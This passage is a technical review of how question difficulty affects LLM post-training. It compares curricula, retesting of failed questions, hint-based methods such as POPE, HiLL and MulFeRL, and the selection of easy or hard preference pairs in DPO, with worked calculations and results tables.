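Kimi k1.5 also used a curriculum, starting training with easier tasks and moving on to harder ones. The benefit is clearest for problems with many steps. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, it solves the problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If it first learns nine of the steps to 99% reliability, its success rate rises to about 46%. *h1* (2025) proves, in a simplified model of such problems, that mastering shorter problems before moving to longer ones avoids exponential growth in the number of samples needed.

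That proof compares a curriculum with training only on long problems. Most developers have both short and long problems, and a random mixture also includes the short ones that provide early successes. This may explain why fixed schedules do so much worse in experiments than in theory. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) compared fixed easy-to-hard schedules with random order on synthetic deduction problems, using the same training budget, several model families, and both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The schedules had no consistent advantage.

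*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) compared easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy orders with uniform mixing in reinforcement learning. Models did better on whichever difficulty they trained on last, but neither order matched uniform mixing overall. Mixing in 20% of earlier material mainly helped with the easier problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) also warns of forgetting under a fixed order, and proposes phasing out easy tasks gradually.

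The best order can also depend on the task. In *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics* (2026), a curriculum scored higher than random order on Sudoku (0.205 against 0.164) but lower on programming (0.580 against 0.607).

Adaptive schedules have better support. Bae and colleagues compared their online filter with schedules that sorted the questions once before training, using the same 20% to 80% band. The online filter averaged 29.8, compared with 26.7 for a schedule based on the model's own starting success rates and 27.8 for one based on a larger model's. In *Ladders of Thought* (2026), an adaptive curriculum also came first, followed by easy-to-hard, random and hard-to-easy orders. But that curriculum uses progressively simplified reasoning traces, so it is weaker evidence about choosing whole questions by success rate.

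### The edge of competence

Filtering questions by difficulty requires some idea of which hard ones are worth keeping. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, studied this with a model whose training data they controlled completely. They generated arithmetic word problems and measured difficulty by the number of operations. They trained a 100-million-parameter model from scratch on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations, then applied GRPO to about 200,000 samples from one of four difficulty ranges.

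| Operations in the GRPO problems | Relation to the starting model | Reward during GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 10 | Covered in pretraining | Levelled off |
| 9 to 12 | Partly covered | Rose substantially |
| 11 to 14 | Not covered, but pass@128 above zero | Rose substantially |
| 17 to 20 | Pass@128 near zero | Stalled |

In testing, an answer counted as correct only if every step was right. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 both in that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations. The largest gain Zhang and colleagues reported was 42%. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, pass@1 improved, but no version of GRPO raised pass@128. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is why Yue and colleagues found no new abilities in mathematics and code, which pretraining covers well.

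They call the productive range the "edge of competence". Its position depends on what the model has already learned. When they kept the GRPO problems at 11 to 14 operations and varied how much of the pretraining data came from the harder end of its range, reward rose little if that share was zero or very large. With a moderate share of 20%, GRPO raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by more than 22 percentage points.

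Developers of large models can apply this experiment's principle, but not its difficulty boundaries. Large models learn from text that nobody has catalogued this precisely, and their hard questions may require unfamiliar facts as well as longer chains of familiar steps. The synthetic problems also all had correct answer keys. Zhang and colleagues recommend re-evaluating the question pool as the model improves, but they didn't test that advice because each of their main comparisons used a fixed range.

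They also recommend selecting questions that the model fails in one attempt but solves in k, which conflicts with the middle band. A question with a 1% success rate has a pass@128 of 72%, so it is well within the edge, but it almost never passes a filter of 30% to 70%. Bae and colleagues reported pass@1, which rewards reliability, while the argument for the edge rests on pass@128. A developer who wants a model to solve new kinds of problem has reason to set the lower threshold much closer to zero.

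### How filters go wrong

Bae and colleagues measured how difficulty estimates go out of date. They saved the batches their online filter chose and tested other versions of the model on them. The model in training failed about half the time throughout, but later batches were progressively harder for the starting model. A list of questions chosen at the start would therefore have excluded many that later became useful.

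Another model's difficulty estimates can be wrong from the start of training. The same batches were easier for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct than for the starting model, but harder than for the finished model. That may be why its ratings made a better fixed schedule than the starting model's, since they were closer to how hard the questions were for the model midway through its training.

Limits on sampling and answer length also cause errors. In *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), the original model solved 24% of a hard training set within 64 attempts, and the share was still rising. With a limit of 16,000 tokens per answer, it solved 44%.

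A sampler can also skip questions without ever testing their difficulty. *Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training* (2026) describes a 250-step run in which the sampler classed many questions as unsolvable and left more than 600 others untried, because it prioritized questions with three to five right answers.

### Retesting dropped questions

A simple rule can correct many of these errors. When a group has no right answers, the developer sets the question aside for, say, 50 steps and then samples one new group. If any answer is right, the question returns to training. If not, the wait doubles. After two failed retests, a person checks the question and its answer key.

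Suppose 100 questions have just failed in groups of eight. The model's success rate is 5% on 40 of them and 1% on another 40, and the remaining 20 have wrong keys. Other training then improves the model between retests, as follows:

| Questions | Success rate at first retest | Expected to return | Success rate at second retest | Expected to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20% | 33.3 | 40% | 6.6 |
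| 40 | 5% | 13.5 | 20% | 22.1 |
| 20 with wrong keys | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The two retests bring back about 75 questions and take about 1,230 answers, or 16 per returned question. That leaves about 25 questions for a person to check, 20 of which have wrong keys. The rule raises the faulty share of the pool from one-fifth to four-fifths, which makes checking much more worthwhile.

Waiting before retrying a question gives the model time to improve. *PAST* (2026) describes retrying immediately, which lowers the chance of skipping a question from (1 − p)^G to (1 − p)^(2G). In this example, an immediate retry would bring back only about 17 questions and take 48 answers for each one, because the model hasn't improved yet. If few questions return after a wait, the model probably hasn't improved enough on them, and the next wait should be longer.

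If the checker accepts 2% of wrong answers, about three of the 20 faulty questions will return at the first retest. A person or a stronger checker should therefore examine the reasoning when a question returns because of a single accepted answer.

Sampling alone may never find very rare successes. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studies problems where success depends on switching to a particular action, which can have a probability as low as 1 in 100,000 per decision. Its method calculates that probability directly from the model and samples only the rest of the attempt. This works when researchers know which action to look for, but they usually don't for mathematics problems.

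A question returned to training after a successful retest may teach the model little beyond the answer to that question. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, training raised the success rate on 60 hard questions that the model had solved at least once, but not on the other 293 hard training questions or on a separate test set. The study doesn't rule out gains on questions that the model already solved some of the time.

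## Hints and partial solutions for unsolved questions

Setting an unsolved question aside helps only if other training eventually makes it solvable. A developer who has a worked solution can instead make the question easier right away by showing the model part of that solution. The question then produces a training signal at its ordinary weight, with no change to the training algorithm. But users won't supply hints, so the method is useful only if what the model learns with a hint still works without one.

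### What a hint changes

Suppose a model solves a question 1% of the time unaided and 40% of the time with a hint. For groups of eight, the earlier formulas give:

| | Without the hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a group with both right and wrong answers | 7.7% | 98.3% |
| Answers sampled per usable group | 104 | 8.1 |
| Average GRPO weight | 0.026 | 0.45 |

The hint raises the question's average weight about 17-fold. Multiplying the advantages by 17 would raise the average just as much, but the increase would come entirely from huge updates on one group in thirteen. If a hint is so generous that the success rate reaches 100%, the signal disappears again.

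However, the update makes right answers more likely *when the hint is in the prompt*. The table can't show whether the 1% success rate without the hint will improve.

### Starting from part of a solution

Privileged on-policy exploration (POPE) uses the opening of a worked solution as the hint. "Privileged" refers to information that the model has only during training, and "on-policy" means that the model learns from answers it wrote itself. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, describe the procedure:

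1. Choose questions that the model fails in all of 128 attempts, and find a human-written solution to each.
2. Cut the solution off at several evenly spaced points. Keep the shortest opening from which the model reaches the right answer at least once. If no opening works, use a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution.
3. Add the opening to the question, with an instruction to study it and continue from where it ends.
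4. Run GRPO on an equal mixture of questions with and without their openings.

When the prompt includes the opening of a solution, the model has to write the rest, and the checker marks only the final answer. GRPO doesn't directly train the model to reproduce the opening, because it is part of the prompt.

An earlier version of the paper, *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration*, compared three ways of choosing how much of a solution's opening to show the model. The shortest workable openings led to the best results, and openings of random length generally came second. When the model always saw the first quarter of the solution, the number of unsolved questions fell no faster than in ordinary reinforcement learning.

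### How the skill could carry over

Qu and colleagues think of the hint as a shortcut to a point from which the model can finish. Suppose the hint in the example supplies an intermediate result that the model needs to reach the answer and finds unaided 2.5% of the time. It finishes from there 40% of the time, which gives the unaided success rate of 2.5% × 40% = 1%.

If training with the hint raises the finishing rate to 90%, the unaided success rate rises to 2.25%, even though the model is no better at finding the intermediate result. The chance that a group sampled without the hint is usable rises from 7.7% to 17%. GRPO can then reward more of the attempts that found the result unaided, which is why the mixture includes questions without openings.

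Learning to finish a solution from an intermediate result achieves nothing if the model never finds that result unaided. Qu and colleagues argue that reasoning models partly escape this problem because they restate, check and revise the steps in the hint, and so get some practice on the part of the solution it supplied. To test this, the researchers told the model not to repeat or paraphrase the hint. Compared with the normal instruction, the model solved more questions with hints but fewer without them.

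The result supports their account, but POPE may still be teaching the model the start of the reference solution. When a model restates that opening in a rewarded answer, GRPO makes the model more likely to write it itself. Remembering a solution and reasoning better would both improve performance on the training questions, so performance on new questions is the better test.

### What POPE achieved, and why easy questions can hurt

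The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, tested without hints. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@16, in percent. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions, and HMMT is usually harder.

| Training questions | Hard training questions | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.6 / 7.4 | 48.1 / 77.3 | 29.1 / 53.0 |
| Hard | 13.6 / 32.9 | 49.6 / 81.4 | 31.0 / 63.8 |
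| Hard, with POPE | 15.5 / 42.5 | 53.1 / 82.6 | 37.8 / 67.5 |
| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2 / 23.8 | 57.2 / 82.5 | 37.2 / 62.8 |
| Hard and 256 easy, with POPE | 14.3 / 38.9 | 58.8 / 83.9 | 38.1 / 67.2 |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2 / 25.1 | 61.9 / 83.8 | 37.0 / 60.1 |
| Hard and 1,000 easy, with POPE | 14.0 / 36.4 | 62.0 / 84.3 | 40.5 / 70.4 |

Ordinary GRPO raised pass@1 on the hard questions surprisingly far without any hints, from 0.6% to 13.6%. Evidently, 128 failed attempts did not mean a success rate of zero. POPE added only two percentage points to pass@1 but almost ten to pass@16, so it mainly widened the range of questions the model could solve.

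Without hints, adding easy questions to the training mixture hurt progress on the hard ones. Qu and colleagues attribute this to "ray interference", a form of negative interference that favours questions already earning rewards. In a smaller experiment with one hard question, adding one unrelated easy question greatly slowed progress on the hard one. Dilution may explain some of the harm in the larger experiment, since the 256 hard questions make up only a fifth of the mixture when combined with 1,000 easy ones. With POPE, the hard questions earn rewards from early on, and their pass@1 stays near 14% in every mixture.

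But the easy questions raised pass@1 on AIME by 12 points, and once 1,000 of them were in the mixture, POPE added practically nothing there, though it still added 3.4 points on HMMT. A developer who mainly wants a model to do better on moderately difficult problems would gain more from easy questions than from hints.

### Training a model to write hints

A fixed opening doesn't adapt to the model's mistake. In HiLL, Xia and colleagues therefore train a second model to write hints. When all eight answers to a question are wrong, the hint writer is given the question, one of the wrong answers and a reference solution, and writes four hints. The main model then answers the question eight times with each hint. The eight answers produced with the best hint replace the failed group in the main model's GRPO update. The four hints and their scores form a group for training the hint writer.

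A hint's score is the product of two factors. One is the chance of getting both right and wrong answers at the success rate the hint produces, which is 98% in the example. The other is

e^(−ρ/0.3)

where ρ, the *hint reliance*, measures how much more probable the model's right answers are with the hint than without it. More precisely, it is the difference in log-probability per token, averaged over the right answers. (Negative values count as zero.) If the model has failed to simplify an expression, "try factoring the left-hand side" suggests something it might well have tried anyway, so reliance is low. Writing out the factors makes reliance high. A hint that states the final answer or a key calculation gets a fixed penalty of −0.2 instead.

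Xia and colleagues justify the second factor with an inequality. If ρ is the total difference in log-probability, not divided by length, then

unhinted success rate ≥ hinted success rate × e^(−ρ)

In the example, ρ must be at least ln 40, or about 3.7, so a hint that helps this much always involves some reliance. The inequality applies to one model at one moment and doesn't predict what training will do. But if training brings hinted success to 90% and total reliance down to 0.5, unhinted success must be at least about 55%. The score uses the per-token average, which doesn't provide this guarantee, so the case for the method depends on experiments.

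The next table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, without hints. SAGE comes from *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026).

| Method | Help during training | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 17.8 | 37.8 |
| GRPO | None | 21.9 | 41.1 |
| LUFFY | One answer per group from DeepSeek-R1 | 14.7 | 41.7 |
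| Scaf-GRPO | Hints from an outside teacher model | 21.5 | 41.0 |
| SAGE | Hints the model writes from a reference solution | 23.9 | 42.3 |
| HiLL, no reliance penalty | Hints from a trained writer | 23.7 | 42.7 |
| HiLL | Hints from a trained writer | 24.6 | 44.2 |

HiLL beat GRPO by about three points on both models, and the reliance penalty accounts for 0.9 and 1.5 of those points. Without the penalty, reliance rose steadily during training. Scaf-GRPO did no better than GRPO on these averages, so hints that produce a signal don't necessarily produce a better model. HiLL took 3.8 times as long per step as GRPO on Llama and 2.6 times as long on Qwen. Since every run had the same number of steps, the comparison doesn't show how well GRPO would have performed with the extra computation.

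The check for leaked answers is also imperfect. One question asks for the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid, which is exactly 25, and the hint that Xia and colleagues present as conceptual mentions "a result just above 25". The model still answered correctly only once in eight attempts, so this leak probably did little harm.

### Feedback on failed answers

A description of what went wrong can also serve as a hint, and it doesn't require a worked solution. In *MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o reads a group of eight wrong answers and describes the main mistake and how to fix it. The model then writes eight new answers with this feedback in a reserved slot in its reasoning. If all of these fail too, it gets one more round of feedback. A question still unsolved after that produces no update.

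If the new group contains both right and wrong answers, GRPO trains on it as usual. If all eight are right, MulFeRL pairs them with the wrong answers from the previous round and trains the model to favour the right ones, much as DPO does. But the answers in each pair belong to different prompts. After the first retry, the update makes the right answer more likely when the prompt includes the feedback, and the wrong answer less likely when it doesn't. For the original question, it therefore only makes wrong answers less likely, and what the model learns about the right answer still has to transfer from the prompt with feedback. The step still seems to help, since leaving it out lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 from 78.7% to 76.1%.

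Li and colleagues trained models on 4,000 mathematics questions, then tested them without feedback, using eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 46.3% with their method and 39.6% with GRPO. Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 68.4% with their method and 61.2% with GRPO.

The gains depend on which model writes the feedback. When a frozen copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct criticized the model's answers, the average was 65.6%. With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B as critic, it was 61.3%, no better than GRPO. The first result is encouraging because it required neither a stronger model nor a reference solution. But the retries also give the model up to 24 attempts at a question instead of eight. At a success rate of 5% per attempt, that alone raises the chance of at least one right answer from 34% to 71%. The ablation that removes the feedback also removes the retries, so it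 can't separate the two effects.

### Rewriting the question

A developer who has only the final answer can reverse the question by hiding one number in the problem, supplying the original answer and asking for the hidden number. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty* tests this on problems that a model had failed in all eight attempts. For the earlier problem about Henry's pills, which cost $41 a day for 14 days, the reversed question would be how many days' worth of pills cost $574.

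The model averaged 36.9 on five mathematics benchmarks after training on the reversed problems, compared with 30.9 after training on the original hard problems and 36.7 after training on the full set. Reversed problems were therefore better training material than the originals, but these scores don't show that the model learned to solve the originals. The gain may come simply from training on solvable questions, since Rahman and colleagues found that even eight solvable questions greatly improved a Qwen model.

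Reversal also preserves errors in the answer key. With the faulty key of 41 for Henry's problem, the reversed question would ask how many days' worth of pills cost $41. The right answer is one, but the checker would mark 14 as correct.

Another option is to narrow down the possible answers. In *Cog-DRIFT*, Chen, Prasad and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had failed 64 times and rewrote them with four answer options, ten options, or part of the answer filled in. They fine-tuned the model on correct answers to each version and tested it on the original questions. It solved 11.1% of them after training with four options, 15.5% with ten and 18.9% with partly filled-in answers.

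Guessing may explain the order. Before training, the model answered 33.8% of the four-option questions correctly. If it either knew the answer or guessed at random, about two-thirds of its right answers were guesses. Memorization is a concern here too, because the original questions have the same answers as the rewritten ones. On other datasets, no single format was enough to improve performance. The full method starts each question with four options and moves to a harder format once the model is right at least half the time. Averaged over six benchmarks, it scored 4.7 points higher than the next-best method with a Qwen model and 3.2 points higher with a Llama model.

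### When hinted success doesn't transfer

Developers can limit dependence on hints by withdrawing them. HiLL and MulFeRL do this automatically, because they intervene only after an unaided group has failed. *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a schedule for a large model from Baidu that shows the beginning of a written line of reasoning and reveals less of it over time. After t training steps, the share revealed is

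initial share × e^(−γ × t × s)

where γ sets the speed and s is the model's pass@k on the question before reinforcement learning. If the model never solved the question, s is zero, and the formula never shortens the hint. The questions that need the most help would therefore keep it for the whole run, however well the model was doing.

A safer rule would depend on current unaided success, but that is hard to measure one question at a time. In the earlier example, unaided success rose from 1% to 2.25%. In 64 attempts at one question, that raises the expected number of right answers from 0.6 to 1.4, which is too small a change to detect. Pooled across 100 such questions with eight attempts each, the expected number rises from 8 to 18. If the pooled count stays flat while hinted success rises, the model is probably learning to use the hints rather than to solve the questions.

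### Hints compared with retries and imitation

Whether hints reduce the sampling needed after a failed group depends on the model's success rate without them. HiLL samples another 32 answers after a failed group, eight for each hint. At a success rate of 1%, getting a usable group without hints takes another 104 answers on average, so hints require fewer. At 5%, it takes only 24, and the right answers among them are to the question as users would ask it. The two methods need the same number of answers at a success rate of about 3.5%, ignoring the compute used to write the hints and train the hint writer.

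Hints and partial solutions also require a reference solution. Competition problems usually come with one, but an expert may need weeks to solve a research-level problem, and an open conjecture has no known solution.

A developer who has a solution could also train the model to imitate it. In Qu and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on the full human solutions raised pass@1 on the hard questions to only 2.0% and lowered it on AIME 2025 from 48.1% to 33.9%. Fine-tuning on the openings of those solutions, followed by the model's own successful continuations, reached 5.1% on the hard questions, compared with 13.6% for ordinary GRPO. Human solutions are short and polished, unlike the long, self-correcting reasoning these models normally produce.

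Yue and colleagues found that distillation extended the range of problems a model could solve, so a stronger model's full reasoning may be better to imitate. The LUFFY results suggest that the benefit depends on the student model. Adding answers from DeepSeek-R1 left Llama-3.2-3B three points below its starting score, while Qwen2.5-7B did slightly better than with GRPO. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that a partial solution may not be enough when a question requires knowledge the model doesn't have, and that the model may then have to learn directly from the reference solution.

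## Hard pairs in preference training

Hints require a known solution. Preference data always include a better answer, so even a request that the model never handles well produces an update. But a pair can still be too hard if the model can't identify what makes one answer better. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for the sum of 62944725 and 438869736559012. Only the preferred answer is correct, but a model that can't add such long numbers can't use correctness to distinguish the two. It may instead learn an accidental difference, such as the commas that appear only in the rejected answer's numbers.

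In 2025, Gao and colleagues recommended dropping hard pairs, while another paper from that year recommended training almost entirely on them.

### How DPO weights a pair

DPO compares the model with a fixed reference, usually a copy from before preference training. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, the margin is

m = β × [ln(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − ln(π(l)/π_ref(l))]

Here π and π_ref are the probabilities that the model and the reference give an answer, and β is a constant. The margin is also called the implicit reward gap. If it is positive, the preferred answer has gained probability relative to the rejected one since training began, and the model is said to rank the pair correctly. The loss for the pair is

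L = −ln σ(m) = ln(1 + e^(−m))

where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) is the logistic function. The slope of the loss with respect to m is

−e^(−m)/(1 + e^(−m)) = −1/(1 + e^m) = −σ(−m)

The reference doesn't change, so lowering the loss moves the parameters in the direction

β × σ(−m) × [∇ln π(w) − ∇ln π(l)]

The factor σ(−m) is the weight of the pair.

| Margin m | Weight σ(−m) |
|---|---|
| −4 | 0.982 |
| −1 | 0.731 |
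| 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.269 |
| 4 | 0.018 |

DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly. A pair ranked wrongly by a margin of 4 has e^4, or about 55, times the weight of one ranked correctly by 4. Under GRPO, by contrast, the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer is wrong.

How strongly DPO favors hard pairs depends on the settings. At the start of training the model and the reference are identical, so every margin is 0 and every pair has the same weight. The weights diverge only as the model learns some pairs before others, and a small β keeps the differences small. Gao and colleagues use β = 0.01. With that β, a margin of 4 means the odds of the preferred answer against the rejected one have risen by a factor of e^400. A pair with a margin of −0.4 gets only 1.5 times the weight of a pair with a margin of +0.4.

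### Measuring how hard a pair is

Gao and colleagues measured difficulty by how long a model takes to learn a pair it doesn't train on. The *learned step* is the training step after which the margin on that pair stays above 0.4. They tracked 300 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 pairs in which a language model rated the answers. Four models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, each trained on ten different subsets of the remaining data. The models learned the 300 pairs in much the same order in all 40 runs.

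Finding the learned step means testing the model after every update. Validation loss is a cheaper measure:

1. Split the dataset randomly into halves and train one model on each half with DPO.
2. Use each model to compute the DPO loss on the pairs in the half it hasn't seen.
3. Do this for three random splits and average the three losses for each pair.

If a single model's loss on a pair is above ln 2 (about 0.69), that model ranks the pair wrongly. The rank correlation between validation loss and learned step was about 0.93 for each of the four models.

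The stable order shows that some pairs are reliably harder than others, but it doesn't show why. A mislabeled pair would also come late in every run.

### What hard pairs do to a model

Gao and colleagues then trained Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on UltraFeedback and on a smaller, cleaner set of about 7,000 pairs from Argilla. They compared training on all pairs in random order, all pairs from easy to hard, and only the easiest 50% or 60% in random order. Including the hard pairs lowered performance. On UltraFeedback, win rate fell by an average of 9.4% across the four models. The easy pairs worked about equally well sorted or shuffled, so the benefit came mainly from leaving out the hard ones.

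These experiments used ArmoRM, a reward model, to judge each model's answers to 805 requests against GPT-4-Turbo's answers. This could bias the result, because reward models also learn from preference data. If ArmoRM has learned the same common patterns that make most pairs easy, it may favour a model that has never trained on the exceptions.

Three tests on Mistral-7B and the Argilla data looked for other explanations of the drop:

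- **Wrong labels.** Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in the hardest 40% of pairs didn't prevent it.
- **A change in the kind of data.** Mixing random pairs into every batch of the easy-to-hard order didn't help either.
- **The learning rate.** Raising or lowering it neither removed nor delayed the drop.

The label test rules out that most of the hardest pairs have wrong labels, but a substantial minority still could. The hardest 40% of the 7,000 pairs is 2,800, so if a quarter of those had wrong labels, swapping them all would correct 700 labels and make 2,100 correct ones wrong. In a more selective test on UltraFeedback, swapping only the labels that ArmoRM flagged as wrong raised Mistral's win rate from 12.5% to 13.1%, though this test relies on ArmoRM's ability to find the errors.

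Gao and colleagues describe the hardest pairs as likely to be mislabelled, to differ in style from the rest, or to involve complex concepts, and their examples suggest that labelling contributes to the difficulty. In one of the three hardest pairs for Mistral, the task is to choose "yes", "no" or "impossible to say". The rejected answer is "Yes", and the preferred one is an excited ramble about passports that never picks an option. In the three easiest pairs, the excited rambles are the rejected answers. A model that has learned this pattern will rank the passport pair wrongly by a wide margin because its label contradicts the others, not because the pair is too subtle. The pairs near the 60th percentile of difficulty include the long addition and a translation from Japanese to Filipino. These are correctly labelled but require skills that a small model may lack.

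### Larger models can use harder pairs

If hard pairs exceed a model's ability, a larger model should benefit from more of them. Gao and colleagues tested this with three sizes of Qwen2.5 on the Argilla data, sorting the pairs from easy to hard and running each size ten times. They fitted a parabola to the win rates and took its peak as the best share of the data to use.

| Model size | Best share of the data |
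|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 64% |
| 7 billion | 71% |
| 14 billion | 81% |

This is their best evidence that difficulty depends on the model, since label errors alone would not obviously make the best share rise with model size. But larger models may also fit odd labels with less damage to what they have learned elsewhere. The result covers only one model family and one dataset, again with ArmoRM as the judge. In a related experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with data ordered by a 3-billion-parameter model's losses than with data ordered by its own.

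### Selective DPO

Selective DPO applies these findings by computing the validation losses, keeping the easiest part of the data, and running ordinary DPO on it from easy to hard. Gao and colleagues kept half of UltraFeedback. They tested the resulting models on AlpacaEval 2, which uses the same 805 requests but has GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, so these results don't depend on ArmoRM. With Selective DPO, Mistral-7B's win rate was 28.9%, compared with 12.5% for DPO, and Llama-3-8B's was 25.3%, compared with 15.5%.

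Judges tend to favour longer answers, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that Selective DPO produces them. On AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, which corrects for this, the gains over DPO are 12.0 points for Mistral and 6.7 for Llama. The DPO scores come from an earlier paper, which makes the comparison somewhat less certain.

Leaving out hard pairs can improve conversation but evidently also remove material that another skill depends on. On the GSM8K word problems, Selective DPO scored below DPO with all four models. The gap was under one point for Gemma, but Mistral fell from 30.4% to 14.5%. Keeping 60% of the data brought Mistral back to 28.6%. Gao and colleagues attribute the lower scores to both the missing mathematical pairs and a chattier style that broke the required answer format.

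### Selecting the hardest pairs instead

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend nearly the opposite. They compute the margin on each pair using a Llama-3 model that has already had preference training, with its earlier version as the reference. They then train a different model on the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins.

Qi and colleagues argue that a model learns more from pairs with small margins because their gradients are larger. They state that the weight σ(−m) is greatest at m = 0, but this holds only if no margin is negative, since the weight keeps rising towards 1 as the margin falls below 0. This matters because they rank pairs by signed margin, so the pairs that the Llama model ranks most wrongly come first. If the model ranks at least 10% of a dataset wrongly, the selection contains no correctly ranked pairs.

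The argument also covers only part of the gradient. The weight multiplies the difference between the gradients of the two answers, and that difference may be small if the answers are nearly the same.

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model with DPO on four datasets and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o as the judge. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate, then the raw win rate, in percent.

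| Dataset | Smallest-margin 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9 / 16.7 | 16.6 / 15.5 | 17.8 / 16.5 |
| Skywork | 20.6 / 19.4 | 19.6 / 18.6 | 18.1 / 17.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 / 19.5 | 17.5 / 17.5 | 18.4 / 16.8 |
| RLHFlow | 19.9 / 19.4 | 18.6 / 18.1 | 18.7 / 17.9 |

The selection beat a random subset on every dataset, but usually by only about one percentage point. With 805 requests, a win rate near 18% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the consistent gains across datasets are stronger evidence than any single gain. The random subset also had a higher raw win rate than the full data on three of the four datasets, so part of the selection's advantage over the full data may come from training on fewer pairs.

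The same selection also helped to train reward models. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, models trained on the selected data scored 1 to 4 points higher overall than models trained on randomly selected data. They did better in difficult conversations on all four datasets, but worse in reasoning on three of them. They beat models trained on the full data overall only on SHP, which records human preferences.

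### Do the two papers conflict?

The two measures of difficulty are nearly the same. Validation loss is −ln σ(m), which rises as the margin m falls, so loss and margin rank pairs in the same order of difficulty if both are computed from the same model.

| Margin | Loss | DPO weight | Selective DPO's order | Qi and colleagues' order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | First | Last |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.5 | Second | Second |
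| −3 | 3.05 | 0.95 | Last | First |

The advice therefore conflicts, but the experiments conflict less because they use different models to compute the margins. Gao and colleagues train those models on half of the same dataset, so a high loss marks a pair that contradicts the pattern in the rest of the data. Qi and colleagues use an outside model, so a negative margin may instead mark a pattern that is consistent across the dataset but that this model hasn't learned. This can't be the whole explanation, however, if rankings carry over between models. Qi and colleagues got similar results with three different margin models, and Gao and colleagues found similar learning orders across four models.

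Qi and colleagues' results also suggest that training on only the most extreme pairs can hurt a reward model. A model trained on the 5% of SHP with the smallest margins scored 62.8% on RewardBench, compared with 70.6% for the smallest-margin 10% and 68.8% for a random 10%. Lack of data is unlikely to explain the lower score, since 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, far more than the selections from the other datasets. The hardest 5% may contain many wrong labels, and adding the next 5% may outweigh their effect.

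Qi and colleagues include a baseline called SDPO, which they attribute to Gao and colleagues. It never beat random selection by length-controlled win rate. This isn't a fair test of Selective DPO, because the baseline kept 10% of the data instead of 50%, and Gao and colleagues had already warned that a very small share leaves only the simplest examples. Qi and colleagues also describe the baseline as using reward-model uncertainty, which Selective DPO doesn't use. Neither paper runs a direct test, which would train one model on equal numbers of easy, middling, hard and random pairs after people had rechecked the labels.

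### Imitating the preferred answer

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, offer a partial reconciliation. They call a pair difficult if its two answers received similar ratings, which differs from using the model's own margin. When they trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs at each of three difficulty levels, easier pairs gave better results.

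The paper that introduced MixDPO suggests that DPO's loss is at fault. The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers, so it can fall even if both become less likely. With β = 0.01, lowering the log-probability of the preferred answer by 10 and that of the rejected one by 50 raises the margin by 0.4, which lowers the loss. The lost probability goes to other answers, which may be worse than either. MixDPO runs DPO on the easier pairs, from easy to hard, then trains the model to imitate the preferred answers in the 7,387 most difficult pairs.

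They also tested Selective DPO again, with GPT-4.1 as the AlpacaEval judge. The cells again give length-controlled, then raw, win rates.

| Model and data | DPO | Selective DPO | MixDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, UltraFeedback | 9.4 / 16.8 | 8.9 / 30.4 | 14.4 / 36.7 |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 5.1 / 4.7 | 3.9 / 5.5 | 7.7 / 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, UltraFeedback | 2.4 / 3.6 | 3.1 / 5.6 | 3.5 / 5.6 |
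| Llama-3-8B, Argilla | 2.9 / 12.2 | 3.6 / 5.2 | 9.2 / 20.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, another set | 19.5 / 20.3 | 3.3 / 1.1 | 29.5 / 25.6 |

Selective DPO's large gains did not reappear in length-controlled scores. On UltraFeedback, Llama's raw win rate nearly doubled while its length-controlled rate fell slightly, so longer answers may explain the whole gain. The collapse on Llama-3-8B-Instruct looks more like a failed run than a fair test of the method. The severe GSM8K loss did not reappear either, with Mistral scoring 28.5% with Selective DPO and 30.5% with DPO.

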